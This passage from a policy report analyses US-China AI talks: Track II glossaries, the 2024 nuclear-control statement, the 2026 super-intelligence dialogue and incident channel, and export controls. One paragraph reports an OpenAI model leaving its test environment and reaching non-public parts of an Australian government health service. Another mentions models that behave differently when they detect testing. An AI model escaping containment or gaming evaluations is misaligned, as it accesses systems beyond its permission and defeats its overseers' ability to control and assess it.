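Xiao, however, thought that progress in official talks would probably depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". In practice, she wanted the governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, to stop treating every AI development as part of a strategic contest, and to leave room for technical exchanges. This is much less than Fu asks for. Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape many of the proposed topics.

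CISS's Chinese translation of the article loses the distinction Duan drew between confidence and trust. "Mutual confidence" becomes 相互信任 (mutual trust), and "technical confidence" in the last paragraph becomes 技术互信 (technical mutual trust). The Chinese headline also differs, calling for practical cooperation alongside competition without mentioning distrust.

Sun's essay is part of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), published in June in the CISS collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* He wrote that "persistent deficits in strategic trust" in arms control, together with the difficulty of verification, hold back work on AI and nuclear weapons. The Chinese edition has 信任缺失, a lack of trust, without "strategic".

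Sun proposed building on the principle Xi and Biden endorsed in 2024, that humans must control nuclear weapons. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. They could also break the use of nuclear weapons into steps and look for those where AI adds danger. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

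Sun thought the two governments could move faster outside the military field, for example on rating AI risks, protecting workers and forecasting disasters. He expected dialogue on ethics and law to help build mutual trust. *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (Sun and Liu 2024) had similarly said that communication could gradually strengthen the foundation for cooperation and trust. Sun did not explain how trust gained from forecasting floods would carry over to nuclear command, where neither side can inspect the other's systems.

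Qi's more pessimistic essay in the same collection argued that without mutual trust or good communication, both armed forces fear falling behind and spend more, and they could "win the race but lose security". In an ordinary security dilemma, two states that only want to be safe frighten each other. Qi considered this situation worse because China and the United States both hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour. If that is right, both are closer to the untrustworthy states in Kydd's model, and honest signals about their aims would not be very reassuring.

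Qi therefore proposed a crisis channel with a very narrow job. It would establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave the question of blame for later. Each side would quickly send the same few facts:

- when the incident happened and which sector it affected
- how confident the sender was about the source
- any signs that someone had faked the incident
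- what the sender had done to contain it

Neither government has to think well of the other to set this up, but a government that caused an incident on purpose would have a reason to lie about it. A fixed format helps a little because the receiver can check some of the details against its own data.

Dong Ting of CISS applied similar reasoning to fake videos. When trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear, and a fake can do damage before anyone checks it. Dong wanted the two governments to have a few hours to consult before responding politically. They could do this without settling any existing disagreement.

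### The CISS–Brookings dialogue

CISS and Brookings have held Track II talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026. The latest, in Munich in February 2026, had more than 40 participants, according to CISS (2026). Early rounds dealt with military AI, including which targets and training data should be off limits. The Munich round covered loss of control over AI systems, misuse by non-state actors, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security.

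The teams reached a few general agreements in the first rounds. Both accepted that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight. Fu also reported work on a norm against using these weapons on civilian infrastructure, such as nuclear power plants and large dams.

Participants described their methods in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled very low trust between the two countries and a fear of an arms race. The teams kept the talks private at first and made time for dinners and side conversations. They also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. This mattered because if one side thinks its rival is rushing ahead because it doesn't know about these failures, it has a reason to cut corners too.

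Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell whether the faulty system was Chinese or American. At some meetings, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. The choice of scenarios also showed what each side considered most dangerous.

The teams also found that they sometimes used the same words to mean different things. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, they compared their governments' definitions instead of looking for the lowest common denominator. This produced two parallel glossaries, although China Daily called the work a "shared glossary". Dong, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the purpose was to understand "why we define things differently".

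CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) was the first Chinese instalment. The American team published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) that August and added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams proposed 20 risk terms and each side then defined nine. The American definitions are not official.

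"Strategic stability" shows why this work is useful. The American glossary defines it in purely military terms, while Foreign Minister Wang's explanation of the 2026 formula added political conditions such as respect for core interests. Two officials could agree to protect "strategic stability" and have very different ideas of what they had promised.

It is hard to show that the dialogue has influenced either government. Participants cite nuclear weapons as an example of its influence. By April 2024 the teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use them, and Xi and Biden endorsed human control over that decision in November. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said the participants were proud of this. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, went further and traced the leaders' agreement to the glossary.

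The timing is consistent with some influence, but the experts had reached their agreement months before they published the glossary. The United States had also committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the American half of the agreement did not depend on Track II. The dialogue's contribution remains speculative without evidence from officials about how they reached the 2024 statement.

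Other evidence of the dialogue's influence on policy is mixed. CISS does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries, so its experts have a way to reach officials. Qi wrote that Track II talks had already had a "tangible policy impact" but gave no example, and called for removing the bureaucratic barriers that keep the talks' findings out of military decisions. The first official AI talks, in May 2024, came after nine rounds of the dialogue. Ryan Hass of Brookings still called the official talks "shambolic" in its podcast *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

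The dialogue offers more evidence about trust between individuals. Xiao said in January 2025 that it had built mutual understanding and trust among the experts, even though trust between the two countries had declined and new sanctions had made meetings harder. So some trust grew out of cooperation, but Xiao was judging her own project, and the participants already wanted to talk. The trust did not visibly spread to the two governments. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in the podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the governments do not trust each other on these issues.

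### American objections and Chinese answers

Some Americans worry that openness is one-sided, and Qi's essay unintentionally supports that concern. For the United States, Qi cited a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The Chinese examples were a position paper and a governance initiative, which urge all countries to be prudent but, as Qi described them, set no such procedure for China's own weapons. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warned that talks could also reveal secret information about a country's offensive or dual-use AI capabilities.

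Fu answered in Paris that Chinese companies often release their models openly, while some large companies elsewhere keep theirs completely opaque. This is a fair point about commercial AI, but it doesn't address concerns about the Chinese military, because outsiders can't learn the rules that Chinese commanders follow from a published model. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the panel with Fu, agreed that openness makes flaws easier to find but worried that bad actors could misuse open models.

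According to the newsletter article, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed in May 2026 that both sides exchange accident reports and methods for testing models. She also said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules defined by the United States alone. Under the exchange she proposed, either side could stop sharing if it got nothing useful back.

Another objection is that Chinese experts are too close to the state to speak freely. Fu spent her career in government, and CISS does work for the foreign ministry. But the American team has similar ties, since Kahl was a senior Pentagon official and Hass worked in the White House. Xiao defends Track II on the grounds that experts can prepare for official talks when governments are not ready to hold them. Edelman made the related point that governments can explore ideas this way and still deny responsibility for them. Experts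 with no access to officials would be less useful for this. The main drawback is that Americans often can't tell whether a Chinese participant is offering a personal view or testing an official one.

Critics also fear that Washington would give up real restrictions in return for mere talk. The 2024 meeting added to this suspicion because the United States sent technical experts while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Some Chinese replies simply return the accusation. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) complained that American politicians, companies and institutions were smearing China's AI industry and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation.

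Xiao's reply is more useful, because she asks only for a pause in new restrictions before talks and does not make repealing existing ones a condition. Washington would give up little by pausing for a few weeks. But Xiao does not say how long the pause should last, and she also wants a technical working group that meets regularly. If another meeting is always coming up, a short pause could become permanent.

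## What the two governments have agreed on AI

Since 2024, Beijing has mostly not waited for good relations before agreeing to AI talks, or walked out when Washington did something it considered hostile. This suggests that trust doesn't have to come before cooperation. But the agreements so far require little of either side, so they are better evidence that China will talk without trust than that it will accept real limits without it.

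### Geneva and Lima, 2024

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to hold when they met near San Francisco. The officials exchanged views on risks and made no commitments. Relations were tense, and on the same day Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars.

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and others. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

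In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment that didn't provide for inspections or define "control". A government could keep to it and still let AI filter the warning data that its leader sees before deciding.

Beijing made this commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons only four months after suspending the official arms control talks. It probably helped that the commitment required little change from either government, since it matched existing American policy and there was no sign that China wanted to let a machine make the decision.

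### Common ground on paper

The Geneva talks produced little even though the two countries shared concerns about AI. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that they had collected the month before the talks. They excluded international declarations to see what each country tells its own people.

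Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by risk and by method of governance. They rated the overlap on a topic strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged. Two of them graded each topic independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

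| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

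Agreement was strongest on topics that have little to do with the rivalry. The American documents measured dangerous capabilities by how much AI would add to someone's ability to build a weapon. A Chinese state think tank that tests models instead grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft. The Chinese documents also contained much less about AI evading human control.

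Siddiqui and colleagues were, to a large extent, comparing a former American administration with Chinese companies. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. The results still suggest that model testing is a reasonable subject for talks, since both countries' documents call for tests before and after release. The weak overlap on disclosure is less encouraging for any scheme to report accidents, because governments will often depend on companies to tell them what went wrong.

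### From the Beijing summit to the first exchange

At the Beijing summit of May 2026, which produced the "strategic stability" formula, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but the agreement committed the governments only to meet. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, described the agreement on 19 May, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026).

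Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" on AI safety. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said Washington could hold talks because "we are in the lead". That reasoning relies on American strength and doesn't require believing that China has good intentions.

Bessent also leads the American side in trade negotiations with China, and trade officials took over the AI talks from the diplomats. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. As a result, the AI dialogue would probably lean toward trade questions, including export controls, according to the same analysis. The change also made it easier for either side to trade AI safety against other issues.

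Relations were strained over the summer. In a call with Bessent on 30 July, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures. According to the Chinese readout, quoted by TTNews (2026), the two sides still agreed to "enhance communication, build mutual trust and dispel doubt". A source familiar with the talks gave a harsher account in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), accusing China of repeated escalation and warning of consequences. Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026) reports that Bessent said in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

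Less than two weeks later, the two trade teams discussed AI anyway. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned meeting as the first official talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term.

The exchange produced no published commitment on AI. Someone involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The remark appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

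### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two governments announced the results on 26 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) listed two results on AI. According to the wording quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the first is a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and the second is "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

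Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two things but kept the term "AI", although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence". The difference may only reflect Trump's taste in words, but it could matter later if Washington takes "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models and Beijing wants to report a failure in an older system.

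The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The September announcement commits the two countries to talk again and set up a channel, but it does not require either to report any particular incident.

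Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents should be reported, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

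A recent case shows how hard the threshold is to set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model had left its intended environment, but it did no known damage and did not affect any Chinese systems. Washington might see no reason to call Beijing about this, while Beijing might think the channel is meant for cases in which a model escapes.

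玉渊谭天 wanted the November talks to settle such questions. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and as serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. A penalty for not reporting would be a much bigger commitment than anything in the official texts. It would also be hard to apply, because if one government hid an accident, the other wouldn't know that it had broken the rules.

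There is no known report, in English or Chinese, that officials held the session due in November. Beijing Daily reported that on 8 October the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred a journalist to the responsible department. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Yonhap thought the White House was probably referring to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the two governments could say they had kept the date. However, Xinhua had promised a "next round", which sounds more like a working session of officials. There is also no public sign that the channel has staff, thresholds or procedures.

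### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Beijing's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. Bessent also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

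Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua published the Chinese readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

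| | Bessent's account | Chinese readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the position | Both leaders | Xi, speaking about what the two countries should do |
| Human role | No major military operation without a human being involved | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Military use | The point of the agreement | No mention |
| Further steps | Other safeguards, which the report of the interview does not specify | More communication and coordination on AI safety risks |

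The two accounts are compatible, since AI that always stays under human control would presumably not start a war by itself. But the Chinese wording leaves Beijing free to say later that it promised nothing about its armed forces. The omission is more noticeable because both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024. Readouts are selective, though, so leaving something out does not amount to denying it.

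Bessent was also inconsistent about what the leaders had agreed. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then spoke only of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few officers would call that a major military action. "Involved" is also vague, because it could mean approving each strike or approving a plan the day before. At most, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to major military actions, and only a statement from Beijing could establish that Xi accepted this.

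Xi's remarks on AI and Taiwan appear next to each other in the readout, but he does not make one depend on the other. He asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Trump replied that Washington does not support Taiwanese independence, longstanding American wording that falls short of the open opposition Beijing has requested.

### Restrictions on both sides

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Xiao Qian had asked governments to avoid this kind of step just before a meeting. Xi still met Trump and called for closer communication on AI safety.

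This is the best evidence in the record that trust is not a strict precondition. The evidence is limited, because China was hosting the summit and still had tariff cuts to settle, which gave it reasons unrelated to AI not to cancel. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs to strain the détente afterwards.

Beijing may also mind the controls less than its diplomats suggest. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, but Bessent said they were ordering few while China built up its own supply. Asia Times (2026) found a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only speed up self-sufficiency. If China's leaders share that view, they can object to the controls and still continue the talks.

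Accusations of copying are a more direct obstacle to work on safety. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models to train a competing model, a technique called distillation. Intellectual property was due to be near the top of the agenda at the September 2026 summit, alongside the risks of advanced models. Joint testing would require one side's experts to question the other side's models at length, which is also how a company collects answers for distillation. Companies that suspect copying will probably be more willing to share test methods than access to their models.

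On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's visit, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, which the US also gives as a reason for its chip controls. The draft is fairly mild, but it makes it harder for Chinese officials to argue that restricting technology is inherently hostile.

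Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He also said that this competition would not affect the military commitment on human involvement. Chinese officials have less reason to separate the two, because they see the same administration proposing safety talks while trying to slow China down.

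### The American argument about talking without trust

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said that Americans who talk to Chinese officials learn where China's AI is going, what has failed and where it is vulnerable, and that without such talks they lose the chance to understand a weakness, "much less how to exploit it".

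This argument works however little Washington trusts Beijing, but it is awkward to make in public. If Americans join the talks to look for weaknesses, Chinese officials have good reason to send people who know little and to disclose less. This would hurt incident reporting most, because an honest report of a failure describes a vulnerability.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a different argument, that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. It was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and appeared on 25 September, a few hours before the White House published its fact sheet, when the summit seemed to have ended with no formal agreement on AI. The obvious objection is the record of the older military hotlines, but Beijing may have more reason to answer a call about AI than one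 about American patrols, because a model that has escaped its developers' control could damage Chinese networks as easily as American ones.

Other specialists want to begin with information that is low-risk to share. At a Brookings event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited facts about worrying incidents, some of them already public, and add more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to contain a model during testing and how to test one that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Neither idea requires a binding promise. Chan still thought official talks were necessary, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

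James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was more sceptical at the same event. He answered "The short answer is no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable model. Lewis said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. His objection applies to ambitious agreements and does not rule out Chan's proposal.

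Conservatives worry more about what the US might concede for good relations. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump not to let arms sales to Taiwan become leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. The warning applies to an AI dialogue, though it wasn't specifically about AI, because China values such a dialogue partly for its effect on the wider relationship. Using the trade channel to discuss AI incidents adds to the risk, because the same officials also bargain over tariffs and rare earths.

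Bessent's justification, that Washington can talk safely because it is ahead, may also weaken as China catches up. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Bessent kept the talks going as the gap narrowed, so either he thinks benchmarks understate the American lead or his willingness to talk never depended on it.
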